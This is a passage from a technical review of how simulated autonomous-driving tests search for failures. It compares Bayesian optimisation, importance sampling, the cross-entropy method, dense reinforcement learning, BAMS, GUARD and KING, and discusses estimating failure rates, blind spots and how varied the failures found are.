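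Mondelli, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Test Automation for Interactive Scenarios via Promptable Traffic Simulation*, did include an equal-budget baseline. They also tested a planner based on model predictive control, this time as it tried to change to the right-hand lane of a highway with one other car nearby. ProSim, a traffic simulator learned from recorded driving, controlled the other car. It generates a driver's behaviour from a goal position, so the search only had to choose that position. The score was the closest distance between the cars.

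For each of three starting positions, Mondelli and colleagues compared 75 runs chosen by Bayesian optimisation with 75 from a Sobol sequence, which spreads points evenly, much like a Halton sequence.

| Other car's starting position | Collisions, Sobol | Collisions, Bayesian optimisation | Mean closest distance, Sobol | Mean closest distance, Bayesian optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In front | 0% | 16% | 2.72 m | 1.91 m |
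| Front right | 12% | 35% | 3.01 m | 1.84 m |
| Behind | 3% | 21% | 4.22 m | 1.98 m |

Over the 225 runs for each method, these rates come to about 54 collisions with Bayesian optimisation and 11 with the Sobol sequence. The first row is the most persuasive, because the Sobol runs produced no collisions there.

This is good evidence that the search finds more collisions per run, at least when there are few parameters to search. It comes from one set of 75 runs per method and starting position, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary if the searches were repeated. The planner also had an obvious weakness, because it assumed other cars would keep a constant speed and stay in their lanes. The collision rate doesn't show how many different faults the search exposed, because a search can find the same one repeatedly. The method also can't cover every kind of dangerous driver, because,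 as Mondelli and colleagues point out, varying a driver's goal does not reproduce drunkenness, distraction or panic.

### Computing cost and waiting

The model becomes slower to fit as runs accumulate. Fitting an exact Gaussian process means solving a system of equations with the $n \times n$ matrix $K$. The computation grows as $n^3$, so ten times as many runs take about a thousand times as much computation.

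The usual defence of the model's computing time is that simulations take far longer, so the case for Bayesian optimisation is much weaker in a fast simulator such as Gigaflow. Winkelmann and colleagues measured training times on a graphics processor of 5.8 seconds for 500 runs and 129 seconds for 10,000. (The growth was well short of cubic with their software, although the two figures average over different scenarios.) Training for 5.8 seconds hardly matters when a simulation takes a minute, but if a simple simulator finishes a run in a hundredth of a second, the tester could have run 580 more scenarios in that time.

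For longer searches, Doumont, Christie and colleagues (2026) fitted the model only to the most recent 100 evaluations in *BO-Arena*, which keeps the computing time for each fit constant. On problems with around 20,000 evaluations, this was competitive with a far more complicated approximation that uses all the data. However, they wanted to find one very good solution. A safety tester may also want to keep track of which regions have already passed, and a model that drops old runs loses that information.

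The basic loop also must wait for each result before choosing the next run. Snoek and colleagues showed how to choose a new run while others are still going, by averaging the acquisition function over the results that the unfinished runs might produce. With batches of 20, a 200-run search takes ten rounds. A tester with enough computers to do all the runs at once would still finish sooner with uniform sampling, though Bayesian optimisation can save computation.

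### Beyond twenty parameters

A scenario with several road users soon has more than 20 parameters, because each road user has its own speed, path and timing. *Standard Gaussian Process is All You Need for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2024) describes a common belief that Bayesian optimisation tends to fail beyond 15 or 20 parameters. *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Doumont, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work reporting that simple versions can do worse than random search above 10 parameters.

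Part of the reason is that scenarios get further apart as parameters are added. Scale every parameter to run from 0 to 1, and the average squared distance between two random scenarios is $D/6$. With a length scale of 0.5 for every parameter, two scenarios at that distance have a correlation of

$$\exp\left(-\frac{D/6}{2 \times 0.5^2}\right) = e^{-D/3}.$$

With two parameters the correlation is 0.51, but with 20 it is about 0.001. Almost every untried scenario then looks unrelated to every run, so the model has no basis for predicting its outcome. The same problem makes the length scales harder to fit. Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025), in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, found that poor starting values make the gradients vanish, so the fitting procedure has no direction in which to improve.

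Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024) propose a simple remedy in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*. They give the model a prior that favours longer length scales as the number of parameters grows. If the length scale increases in proportion to $\sqrt{D}$, the correlation in the calculation above stays at 0.51 whatever the number of parameters. With this change, the standard method clearly outperformed specialised alternatives on several real-world tasks. *BO-Arena*, by Doumont and colleagues, tested it on six problems with 60 to 6,392 parameters and concluded that there isn't yet enough evidence that any more complex method does better.

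The old limit of twenty parameters is therefore out of date as a general rule, but removing it may not help much with driving tests. The six problems include reducing the mass of a car design and controlling a simulated humanoid, and none is a search for driving failures. Using longer length scales also means assuming that the score changes gradually with each parameter. That is reasonable for braking distances, but it makes the model assign even less probability to a narrow fault between two safe runs.

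Winkelmann and colleagues fitted Gaussian processes and three other kinds of model to four simulated driving scenarios with 5 to 20 inputs, including emergency braking and parking. The models' accuracy seemed to depend more on how complicated the car's behaviour was than on the number of inputs. Mondelli and colleagues instead kept the number of search parameters small by using the traffic simulator to turn a goal position into a full trajectory.

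### Sudden failures and noisy scores

The squared exponential kernel assumes that scores vary very smoothly. Snoek and colleagues called its functions "unrealistically smooth" for practical problems and used a *Matérn* kernel, which allows rougher ones. Mondelli and colleagues also used a Matérn kernel, and Winkelmann and colleagues used one that allows particularly rough functions.

A rougher kernel only partly solves the problem, because the usual kernels assume the same degree of roughness everywhere. In a cut-in, an example from Winkelmann and colleagues, the result hardly changes between time gaps of 10 and 8 seconds, but it can change greatly between 3 seconds and 1. A single length scale has to be a compromise between the two regions.

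Randomness in the simulation causes similar difficulties. If the same scenario can get different scores, the tester adds a noise variance to the diagonal of $K$ so that the model doesn't treat each score as exact. This standard correction assumes equal noise in every scenario. But a policy may behave much less predictably when it is on the borderline between braking and overtaking than when the road ahead is empty, and those borderline cases are often the ones a tester cares about.

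When Awasthi and colleagues scored runs only by whether the solver succeeded or failed, every successful run got the same score, so the search explored uncertain regions until it found a failure by chance. Scoring by sideways displacement gave the search a gradient to follow, but sometimes led it away from solver failures. Winkelmann and colleagues suggest designing safety measures with continuity in mind, since existing ones were made for people to interpret rather than for models to fit.

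A better measure can't reveal a fault that gives no warning, such as the 60-metre fault. Testers can sample some of the runs uniformly, but a small share gives little protection. If 40 of 200 runs are uniform, there is only a 15% chance that at least one of them hits the 60-metre fault.

### One minimum or the whole boundary

The standard acquisition rules were designed to find a single best value, which suits engineers tuning a learning algorithm because they need only one good setting. A safety tester needs to find different faults. After finding a collision at a margin of −8.3 m, a tester learns little from finding one at −8.33 m. Yet expected improvement counts only scores lower than the current worst, so the second collision would count as an improvement, while a separate fault with a score of −5 would not.

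Testers can keep the Gaussian process and change the acquisition function. Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues (2021), in *Scenario Optimisation and Sensitivity Analysis for Safe Automated Driving Using Gaussian Processes*, searched for the boundary between safe and unsafe scenarios. Winkelmann and colleagues did the same with the function

$$a(x) = 1 - 2\,\bigl|P_{\text{fail}}(x) - 0.5\bigr|,$$

where $P_{\text{fail}}(x)$ is the model's probability that scenario $x$ fails. The function is highest where failure and success look equally likely. In the cut-in example, once the run at 5 m has ended in a collision, it peaks at a gap of about 17 m. The true boundary is at 13.3 m. A run at 17 m passes and helps to locate the boundary, whereas the confidence-bound rule chose 11 m and found another collision.

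Winkelmann and colleagues drew new runs in batches, sampling more heavily where this function was high. After 5,000 or 10,000 runs, depending on the scenario, they used each model to pick out likely failures from a separate set of scenarios. With the threshold set to catch 90% of the real failures, the Gaussian process produced a selection in which failures were at least 100 times as common as in evenly spread runs. Catching the remaining 10% was much harder. In some cases, failures were no more common in a selection broad enough to include all of them than in evenly spread runs.

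## The case for targeted sampling with statistical correction

Most runs under uniform sampling end without a failure, and a Bayesian search doesn't measure the failure rate. To find failures and estimate that rate from the same runs, some researchers aim the sampler at likely failures. They record how much more often it draws each scenario than that scenario occurs in real traffic, and divide each result by that factor when they estimate the failure rate.

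A tester has to plan for this correction in advance, because nobody can apply it afterwards to an ordinary Bayesian search. In the search described above, with the closing speed fixed at 10 m/s, two of the first five runs (40%) ended in collisions, although only about 10% of the gaps at that speed fail. If the search had stopped one run earlier, the share would have been 25%. These percentages depend on the acquisition rule and the stopping point as well as on the car. Weights can't correct them, because the rule picks one scenario with certainty and gives every other scenario a probability of zero, so the tester has no useful probability to divide by.

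The tester could instead average the Gaussian process's predicted failure probabilities over the natural distribution, but the estimate would be only as accurate as the model. In the example, it would almost entirely omit the 60-metre fault's contribution, because the model predicts that gaps around 60 m are safe.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester draws scenarios at random from a known density $q(x)$. To see how the correction works, take the failure rate as defined earlier, with $Op(x)$ for the natural distribution, and multiply and divide by $q(x)$:

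$$\theta = \int_D I(x)\,Op(x)\,dx = \int_D I(x)\,\frac{Op(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx.$$

The right-hand side is the average of $I(x)\,Op(x)/q(x)$ over scenarios drawn from $q$. With $n$ draws, the estimate is therefore

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,w(x_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{Op(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The ratio $w(x)$ is the scenario's *weight*. If the sampler draws a scenario 1,000 times as often as real traffic produces it, a failure in that scenario counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as $q$ is above zero wherever a failure can naturally occur.

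The choice of $q$ still affects the precision. The variance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\theta}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\int_D \frac{I(x)\,Op(x)^2}{q(x)}\,dx - \theta^2\right),$$

which is large if the sampler rarely visits a region where natural failures are comparatively common. It falls to zero for $q^*(x) = I(x)\,Op(x)/\theta$, the natural distribution restricted to failures. Every run then fails and has a weight of exactly $\theta$, so a single run would give the answer. Nobody can use this sampler, because it requires knowing $\theta$ in advance, but it shows what to aim for: failures, in their natural proportions.

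### Savings and blind spots

In the cut-in example, 1 natural cut-in in 10,000 is a short-gap collision. Suppose a sampler puts half its runs in that region, in natural proportion within it. Each collision then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If $k$ of $n$ runs land there, the estimated collision rate is $0.0002\,k/n$, with a relative error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 - 0.5}{0.5\,n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

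That is 10% after 100 runs, compared with the 999,900 natural runs calculated earlier.

This calculation overstates the method's advantage, since it assumes the sampler already knows where the collisions are and how often they occur in traffic. A real tester might know only that short gaps are risky and that, say, 1 natural cut-in in 1,000 has a gap below 15 m. If half the runs sample those gaps in the proportions found in traffic, a tenth of that half will crash, and reaching an error of 10% takes 1,900 runs, still more than 500 times fewer than with natural sampling.

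The 60-metre fault is a more serious problem. A sampler that never visits it gives an estimate of about 0.010% instead of the true 0.015%, a third too low. The standard error from the 100 runs would still be about 10% of the estimate, so the usual 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.008% to 0.012% and exclude the true rate. The tester would see no sign in the data that the sampler had missed a fault.

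Spreading the other half of the runs over the rest of natural traffic satisfies the condition on $q$ but hardly helps in practice, because the chance of hitting the fault in 100 runs is about 0.25%. A hit would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate to 2%, more than 130 times the true rate. The estimate is correct on average here only because a rare, large overestimate offsets hundreds of underestimates.

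Spreading that half uniformly over the rectangle works much better. The 60-metre fault then gets 0.2% of all runs, and each hit has a weight of about 0.025 (if natural cut-ins are spread evenly within the strip). The tester can estimate the total failure rate to within 10% in about 5,500 runs. That is 55 times the 100 runs of the first calculation, but natural sampling would need about 670,000. Uniform sampling is therefore useful within a targeted method, because it can catch failures that nobody thought to look for.

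### Learning where to sample

The *cross-entropy method*, which VerifAI offers as one of its samplers, can learn a suitable $q$ in rounds. The tester first picks a family of distributions, such as normal distributions with adjustable means. Each round then has four steps:

1. Draw scenarios from the current sampler, which is the natural distribution in the first round, and run them.
2. Set a temporary failure threshold that only the worst few per cent of the scores fall below. Once that would be stricter than the real threshold, use the real one.
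3. Weight each run below the threshold by $Op(x)/q(x)$.
4. Refit the sampler to the weighted runs.

Step 4 is a weighted maximum-likelihood fit. With $v$ for the adjustable parameters, $s_i$ for the score of run $i$ and $\gamma_k$ for the threshold in round $k$, the new parameters are

$$v_{k+1} = \arg\max_v \sum_{i:\,s_i \le \gamma_k} w(x_i)\,\log q_v(x_i).$$

Once the real threshold applies and there are enough runs, this picks the member of the family closest to the ideal sampler $q^*$ in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

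Suppose again that every car cuts in at a closing speed of 10 m/s, and leave the 60-metre fault aside. Natural gaps have a median of 40 m, and their logarithm is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, so about 1 cut-in in 8,000 ends in a collision. The sampler keeps this shape but can move its median. With the worst 10% of runs setting the temporary threshold, and enough runs that chance plays no part, the rounds go as follows:

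| Round | Sampler's median gap | Runs that end in a collision | Refit to runs with gaps below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 m | 0.01% | 27.2 m |
| 2 | 23.6 m | 2.8% | 16.1 m |
| 3 | 14.8 m | 37% | 13.3 m |
| Final sample | 12.4 m | 60% | – |

In the third round, the temporary threshold reaches the true collision boundary. Estimating the collision rate to within 10% then takes about 410 runs from the final sampler, compared with 800,000 from the natural distribution. The 410 runs do not include those used in the learning rounds.

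A sampler with one peak can't concentrate on two distant kinds of failure. If the early rounds turn up only one of them, the later rounds move away from the other.

### A highway test

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) applied the cross-entropy method to complete driving systems. In their simulation, the ego vehicle and five other cars drove along about 2 km of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California. The group modelled the natural distribution by training neural networks to imitate drivers in recorded highway traffic. A scenario consisted of the cars' starting positions, angles and speeds, and 404 network weights that determined how the other drivers behaved. Each run was scored by its shortest time to collision.

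They first tested a policy that steered using a laser scanner. At the strictest threshold, 100,000 runs from the learned sampler gave a failure rate of 19.8 per million, with a standard error of 8.9. The same number of runs from the natural distribution gave 20 per million, with a standard error of 14.1. A much larger natural sample of 1.3 million runs gave 12.4 per million.

This comparison leaves out the 500,000 runs used to learn the sampler (100 rounds of 5,000). If the group had spent all 600,000 runs on natural sampling, the standard error would have been about 4.5 per million, half that of the cross-entropy method. Learning the sampler was therefore not worthwhile for a single estimate, but it might be if a developer could reuse the sampler on later versions of the software.

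The results for the second policy, which steered by camera, are stronger evidence for targeted sampling. Its simulations ran about 15 times slower, so the group used only 20,000 runs for learning and 50,000 for the final estimate. The learned sampler produced up to 18 times as many dangerous runs as natural sampling. At the strictest threshold for which they give estimates, the learned sampler's standard error was 18 per million, compared with 46 for 50,000 natural runs. Adding the 20,000 learning runs to the natural sample would still have left its standard error at about 39. But the advantage disappeared for more common events, and at the loosest threshold natural sampling had the smaller standard error.

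The weights are also useful to engineers. A plain search for failures returns a list of crashes without showing which ones are likely on the road. O'Kelly and colleagues point out that engineers can use the natural density of each scenario to rank the failures and fix the most likely ones first. Engineers can also learn from the sampler's choices, since it boxed the ego vehicle in and made the cars behind it about 20% faster.

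### Long drives and dense reinforcement learning

Weights become unstable when the sampler controls other drivers throughout a long drive. Suppose that another driver in situation $s_t$ naturally takes action $a_t$ with probability $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, and that the sampler changes this to $\tilde{\pi}(a_t \mid s_t)$. The weight of the whole drive is the product

$$w = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\tilde{\pi}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

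A 20-second drive with ten decisions a second has 200 steps. If each ratio averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, independently of the others, the variance of their product is about 30 million, and a few drives with huge weights would dominate the estimate. If the sampler interferes at only ten steps and lets the other drivers behave naturally at the other 190, the ratios at those 190 steps are exactly 1 and the variance is about 1.4.

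Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues built their test environments on this idea. In their best-known study, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), they used reinforcement learning to train the surrounding cars to make dangerous manoeuvres at the right moments. Ordinary reinforcement learning does badly at this because almost every step of a normal drive is uneventful and crashes are very rare. The dense version deletes the uneventful steps, joins the critical ones, and passes the reward for a crash back along the shortened chain.

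The group tested real cars among virtual traffic on two tracks in Michigan. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), the university's account of the study, reports a 99.99% reduction in test miles, which is a factor of ten thousand. Its headline gives a smaller figure, a thousandfold saving in time and cost.

To choose a dangerous manoeuvre, such a sampler needs the probability that the ego vehicle will crash after it. That probability is unknown before the test, so the sampler estimates it with a *surrogate*, a simpler driving model that stands in for the real policy. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Dense Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with Feng as a co-author, simulated an overtaking manoeuvre with a surrogate that was more cautious than the car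 being tested. The estimated crash rate never reached the true one. The sampler rarely created situations in which the tested car would crash but the surrogate would not, which is the same kind of error as leaving out the 60-metre fault.

Yang and colleagues then combined three surrogates with different driving styles. When the surrogates had equal shares, the estimates agreed with those from natural sampling for all three policies tested. They also used dense reinforcement learning to adjust the shares to the car being tested. For the first policy, natural sampling needed 123 million tests on average to reach a confidence interval of 30% either side of the estimate. The equal mixture needed 4.5 million and the adjusted one 2.8 million.

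The first policy was an easy case because it was identical to one of the surrogates, and the adjustment gave that surrogate 95% of the mixture. But the method also needed 43 times fewer tests than natural sampling for a learned policy that matched none of the three surrogates. These savings are far smaller than the Michigan figure, though they come from a different driving situation. The mixture also directs sampling only towards failures that at least one surrogate shares. If all three surrogates detect a car at 60 m, for example, the mixture will not direct sampling towards cases where a fault in the ego vehicle's sensors matters at that distance.

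### Waymo's Bayesian version

Aman Sinha, one of O'Kelly's co-authors, later led work at the robotaxi company Waymo that combines importance sampling with the Gaussian process models described earlier. *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues, 2025) presents the method, called BAMS. It is meant to find failures that are both new and likely in traffic, and to estimate the failure rate.

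BAMS draws its scenarios from driving logs. The group used 44,911 logged segments from a public Waymo dataset and treated them as the natural distribution, so each segment has a probability of 1 in 44,911. This avoids fitting a density to natural traffic, but it also limits the method to finding failures in situations similar to those in the logs.

The group first had to turn each logged segment into a short list of parameters. They drew the segment from above, showing the road layout, the other road users and the ego vehicle's motion. One neural network condensed this picture into 512 numbers, and a second reduced those to 12, which form the segment's *embedding*. Similar situations should have similar embeddings, so a Gaussian process can use the score of one segment to predict the scores of others.

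#### Choosing informative segments

For each segment $x$, the model gives a probability of failure $P_{\text{fail}}(x)$. The *point variance* is

$$h(x) = P_{\text{fail}}(x)\,\bigl(1 - P_{\text{fail}}(x)\bigr),$$

which, like Winkelmann and colleagues' boundary function, is largest when passing and failing look equally likely. Sinha and colleagues prove that the average of $h$ over all segments is an upper limit on the variance of the model's own estimate of the failure rate. BAMS therefore looks for the set of runs $B$ that would make this average as small as possible:

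$$J(B) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\bigl[h(x_j)\text{ after running } B\bigr].$$

The expectation is over the scores that the runs in $B$ might produce under the model. Winkelmann and colleagues' function scores each scenario on its own, but BAMS accounts for what a run would reveal about all the other segments. It gives a higher value to an uncertain segment with hundreds of close neighbours than to an isolated one, and in driving logs the segments with many close neighbours show common situations.

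Finding the best set of segments would mean comparing too many combinations, so BAMS builds the set one segment at a time. It also splits the segments into six clusters and searches each separately, which made this step 17 times faster.

BAMS can combine full evaluations with smaller ones that take less compute. In the experiment, a full evaluation simulated each segment 32 times and used the 25th percentile of time to collision as the score. The smaller evaluation ran only five simulations, so it took 5/32 of the compute but gave a noisier score. BAMS models this noisier score as the full score plus an error learned from the data. It divides the expected reduction in uncertainty by the compute required, and chooses the evaluation with the highest ratio. A developer could reduce compute in other ways, such as by simulating traffic that doesn't react to the ego vehicle.

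#### The test on 44,911 segments

The group set the failure threshold so that 1% of segments, about 449, counted as near-accidents. BAMS first used the equivalent of 20 full evaluations on random segments, then two batches of 15 on segments it selected. The group used the resulting model to draw about 2,250 segments for full evaluation, with probabilities proportional to $P_{\text{fail}}(x)^{2.5}$. They knew these probabilities, so they could weight the results to get an estimate that is right on average even if the model is wrong.

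The table compares BAMS with some of the alternatives, each with the same number of runs in the final sample. The relative variance is the variance of the estimated failure rate divided by the square of the true rate.

| Method | Failures found | Relative variance |
|---|---|---|
| BAMS | 51.1% | 0.0085 |
| BAMS without cheap simulations | 38.8% | 0.0097 |
| Same model, fitted to random segments, with cheap simulations | 46.0% | 0.0143 |
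| Same model, fitted to random segments, without cheap simulations | 36.8% | 0.0570 |
| Cross-entropy method | 9.6% | 0.0443 |
| Importance sampling by predicted difficulty | 5.1% | 0.0540 |
| Monte Carlo | 4.8% | 0.1350 |

Sinha and colleagues summarise these results in the abstract, saying that BAMS finds 10 times as many issues as Monte Carlo and importance sampling, with variances 15 and 6 times narrower. BAMS found about 230 of the 449 failures, compared with about 22 for Monte Carlo. The importance-sampling baseline used difficulty scores learned from earlier versions of the driving software and found hardly more failures than chance, so those scores were apparently a poor guide to where this planner would fail.

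The factor of 15 is probably too high. For 2,250 independent draws in which every segment is equally likely, the binomial formula gives a relative variance of about 0.044, a third of the figure in the table. The Monte Carlo baseline sampled segments according to random scores, which may have added variance. BAMS reduces the variance about fivefold compared with 0.044. The tenfold gain in failures found isn't inflated in this way, because 2,250 equal-chance draws from 44,911 segments would find about 5% of the failures.

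In the third row, the group fitted the same model to segments chosen at random and still found 46% of the failures, compared with 51% for BAMS. Most of the gain in discovery therefore came from having a model and simulations that take little compute, and less from choosing the first runs well. The choice of runs helped more with estimating the failure rate, where it cut the variance by 40% with those simulations and by more than 80% without them.

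BAMS does not remove the blind spot either. It raises the model's failure probabilities to the power 2.5 to concentrate the final sample on likely failures, so a segment given a 1% chance of failure is 100,000 times less likely to enter the sample than one given a 100% chance. An unexpected fault can therefore be missed in most samples and cause a large overestimate in the rest. The failure rate in the test was also 1%, which is higher than the rate of real crashes, and the group tuned the exponent and other settings on the same data. How well the method would measure a rate of 1 in 100,000 is still unknown.

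### Mapping where the car fails

GUARD, a method from the self-driving company Waabi, starts from a different question. Tu, Suo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, wanted to divide a scenario's whole parameter space into regions where the car passes, regions where it fails, and regions where the outcome is still uncertain. GUARD fits a Gaussian process to the scores and chooses the next run with a rule called Straddle:

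$$a(x) = \beta\,\sigma(x) - |\mu(x) - \gamma|.$$

The first term gives more weight to uncertain scenarios, and the second to those with predicted scores near the failure threshold $\gamma$. Tu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5. This rule ranks 15 m highest among the gaps in the earlier table for the cut-in search. At that gap, the car passes the test by only 1.7 m. The lower confidence bound ranked 5 m highest, which is well inside the collision region.

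The GUARD study tested a motion planner in ten kinds of scenario, including cut-ins, merges and a braking car ahead. Each kind had five parameters and was limited to 1,000 runs. A run failed if the ego vehicle came within a metre of another road user. GUARD classified 94% of the parameter space and identified 59% of the failing part, while a grid search classified 88% and identified 25%. Of the space that GUARD marked as safe, 5.9% actually failed, compared with 19% for the grid search.

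The advantage over ordinary Bayesian optimisation was small. The same model identified 52% of the failing space when it used the lower confidence bound instead of Straddle, and 6.0% of the space it marked as safe was actually failing. The differences from Straddle's results are similar in size to the variation between repeated trials. Tu and colleagues suggest the advantage was small because the failing regions were so small that even the worst failures lay close to the boundary.

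GUARD's map can show a developer what an update has broken. When the group made the planner more aggressive, the share of the space classified as failing rose from 18.5% to 24.0%, and they could pick out scenarios that only the new version failed. But these are shares of a parameter space, so a tester would have to weight each region by its natural frequency to get a failure rate. Even then, the regions marked as failing would miss 41% of the failing space. To estimate the rate, a tester would do better to use the map to design $q$, then draw a weighted sample that also covers the regions marked as safe.

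### Failure rates as evidence for approval

Developers want to estimate failure rates in simulation because road tests alone are too slow. O'Kelly and colleagues cite Kalra and Paddock's (2016) estimate that demonstrating a self-driving car's safety on the road would take hundreds of millions of miles, and possibly hundreds of billions. A developer would have to repeat the road tests after each major change to the software.

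However, a low failure rate isn't always enough for a regulator. Under UN Regulation No. 157, a reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision is evidence against a lane-keeping system, however small its statistical weight. An assessor who applies this rule needs the failing scenarios themselves, and statistical correction matters less. Tu and colleagues divide scenarios into safe, unsafe and unknown regions, and connect this division to ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that arise even when no component has broken. The division also classifies scenarios without estimating how often they occur.

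Where a developer does claim a failure rate, the number of runs may be the easiest part to check. The weights depend on the natural distribution, which someone has to estimate from traffic data. Suppose the tester in the cut-in example believes that 1 natural cut-in in 1,000 has a gap below 15 m, but the true figure is 1 in 500. The estimated rate of short-gap collisions will then be half the true rate, and more simulation will only make the wrong estimate more precise. Simulator errors also matter. In the example described earlier, Zhao and colleagues allowed two percentage points for simulator bias, which is more than 100 times the failure rate of 0.015% in the cut-in example.

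## Do targeted samplers find many kinds of failure or one?

In the lane-change test by Mondelli and colleagues, Bayesian optimisation produced about 54 collisions and a Sobol sequence produced 11. The 54 collisions could come from many separate weaknesses or from a single one. If one repair would prevent them all, the developer has learned little more from them than from one collision. *Sample diversity* is how widely a sampler's scenarios are spread across kinds of situation and failure.

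A targeted sampler can find more failures than uniform sampling but fewer kinds. In the cut-in example, 200 uniform runs produce 4.4 failures on average. They have a 97% chance of including a short-gap collision and a 55% chance of including the 60-metre fault, so they reveal about 1.5 of the two kinds on average. Suppose a Bayesian search produces short-gap collisions in 150 of its 200 runs and never tries a gap between 60 and 62 m. It finds 34 times as many failures, but all of them are short-gap collisions.

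A smooth model makes this outcome likely. In the earlier search, a safe run at 55 m led the Gaussian process to predict with near certainty that 61 m was safe too, and more safe runs nearby would only have strengthened that prediction.

### Measuring variety

One approach is to sort failures into clusters of similar cases and count the clusters. *Dynasto* combines reinforcement learning with a search over starting conditions, and *Dynasto* (2026) reports that about 200 unique failures of each tested system came down to about 12 patterns. The count depends on how finely the clustering algorithm divides the failures. The common *k-means* algorithm always returns the number of clusters, $k$, that the analyst asks for. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, therefore repeated the count for every $k$ from 2 to 40. If $g_k(e)$ is the cluster that contains failure $e$, a method that finds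 the set of failures $E$ covers

$$N_k(E) = |\{g_k(e) : e \in E\}|$$

clusters. A single failure is enough to cover a cluster, so some researchers also report the *entropy*, which measures how evenly the failures are spread. With a share $p_j$ of the failures in cluster $j$, it is

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j.$$

Under uniform sampling of the cut-in, about 82% of failures are short-gap collisions and 18% are 60-metre faults, which gives an entropy of 0.68 bits. If the split were 99% to 1%, the entropy would be 0.08 bits, even though both kinds would still be present.

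Another approach is to divide the possible behaviours into a grid. *CaDRE* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes each run by three measures: how strongly another car's steering was changed, when that car hit the ego vehicle or came closest to it, and from what direction. The grid has $10 \times 20 \times 20 = 4{,}000$ cells. *Coverage* is the share of cells that contain at least one scenario. The *quality-diversity score* adds up the highest danger score from each filled cell, so it rises when a search fills a new cell or finds a more dangerous scenario for one already filled.

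Measures based on distance don't require clusters or cells. *Dispersion* is the largest distance from any point in the space to its nearest sample. *Discrepancy* compares the share of samples in each box-shaped region with the region's share of the volume. Lower values of both mean better coverage.

### Bayesian optimisation against random sampling

*Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues, 2022) compares five samplers, with 250 CARLA scenes run for each. The scenes varied in weather, time of day, traffic, road segment and camera faults. One sampler, random neighbourhood search, drew scenes at random and tried similar ones whenever it found a high risk. Another, guided Bayesian optimisation, fitted a Gaussian process to the earlier results. The last column below is the share of high-risk scenes multiplied by the number of scenes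 each sampler completed in an hour.

| Sampler | High-risk scenes | Clusters | Diversity score | Scenes per hour | High-risk scenes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 66% | 3 | 0.02 | 47 | 31 |
| Halton | 71% | 2 | 0.07 | 51 | 36 |
| Grid | 56% | 2 | 0.14 | 49 | 27 |
| Random neighbourhood search | 83% | 6 | 0.19 | 46 | 38 |
| Guided Bayesian optimisation | 92% | 4 | 0.63 | 19 | 17 |

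Bayesian optimisation produces the highest share of high-risk scenes but finds the fewest per hour. Ramakrishna and colleagues attribute this to the Gaussian process computation, which added more than two minutes per scene. Winkelmann and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to 500 runs in only 5.8 seconds on a graphics processor, so faster software might remove most of this disadvantage. However, Ramakrishna and colleagues also gave the Bayesian sampler an advantage by supplying it with the results of earlier random runs.

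The diversity score measures how much average risk varies between clusters of scenes, not how many kinds of failure a sampler finds. The group sorted each sampler's scenes into clusters, averaged the risk within each cluster, and took the variance of those averages. A sampler that found four different kinds of scene, all equally dangerous, would score zero. One that found a safe cluster with an average risk of 0.2 and a dangerous one with an average of 1.0 would score 0.16.

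The cluster counts are also hard to interpret. Evenly spread samples form no natural clusters, so a low count for random or Halton sampling may reflect good coverage. The two new samplers limited how much some variables could change from one scene to the next, which tends to produce dense groups. Ramakrishna and colleagues attribute the high diversity scores to sampling more scenes around ones already known to be risky, which is closer to repetition than to variety.

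A scene can count as high-risk even if the car drives through it correctly, because the risk score adds actual violations, such as running a red light, to an estimate of danger that depends partly on the weather and on whether the camera is blurred or blocked. Violations were uncommon, and random neighbourhood search found more scenes with them than Bayesian optimisation did.

*KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) made a fairer comparison, but only of how often each method found a collision. It used 80 routes in CARLA, each with one, two and four other cars, for a total of 240 scenarios. Each method had 180 seconds per scenario on a graphics processor to make another car collide with the ego vehicle without leaving the road or hitting a third car. The searches adjusted the other cars' steering and acceleration at 80 time steps, so they had to set 160 numbers for one car and 640 for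 four.

Random search found a collision in 160 of the 240 scenarios and Bayesian optimisation in 156. CMA-ES, an evolutionary search that repeatedly shifts a normal distribution towards its best samples, found one in 164. The Gaussian process used in Bayesian optimisation gave no advantage with so many parameters, and it took so long to run that Bayesian optimisation made about a fifth fewer attempts than random search in the time available.

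KING found collisions in 198. It uses a simple formula to calculate the cars' positions from their steering and acceleration, and differentiates that formula to find how each action should change to bring the cars closer. One simulation therefore shows KING how to change all 640 numbers, but gives Bayesian optimisation only a single score.

Hanselmann and colleagues also sorted KING's collisions into six clusters, including cut-ins, head-on crashes and side impacts at junctions. They first discarded collisions that a rule-based expert driver couldn't avoid, about a fifth of the scenarios. But they didn't cluster the other methods' collisions, so the clusters don't show whether KING's failures were more varied than those from random search. Some of the variety came from starting a separate search on each of 80 routes.

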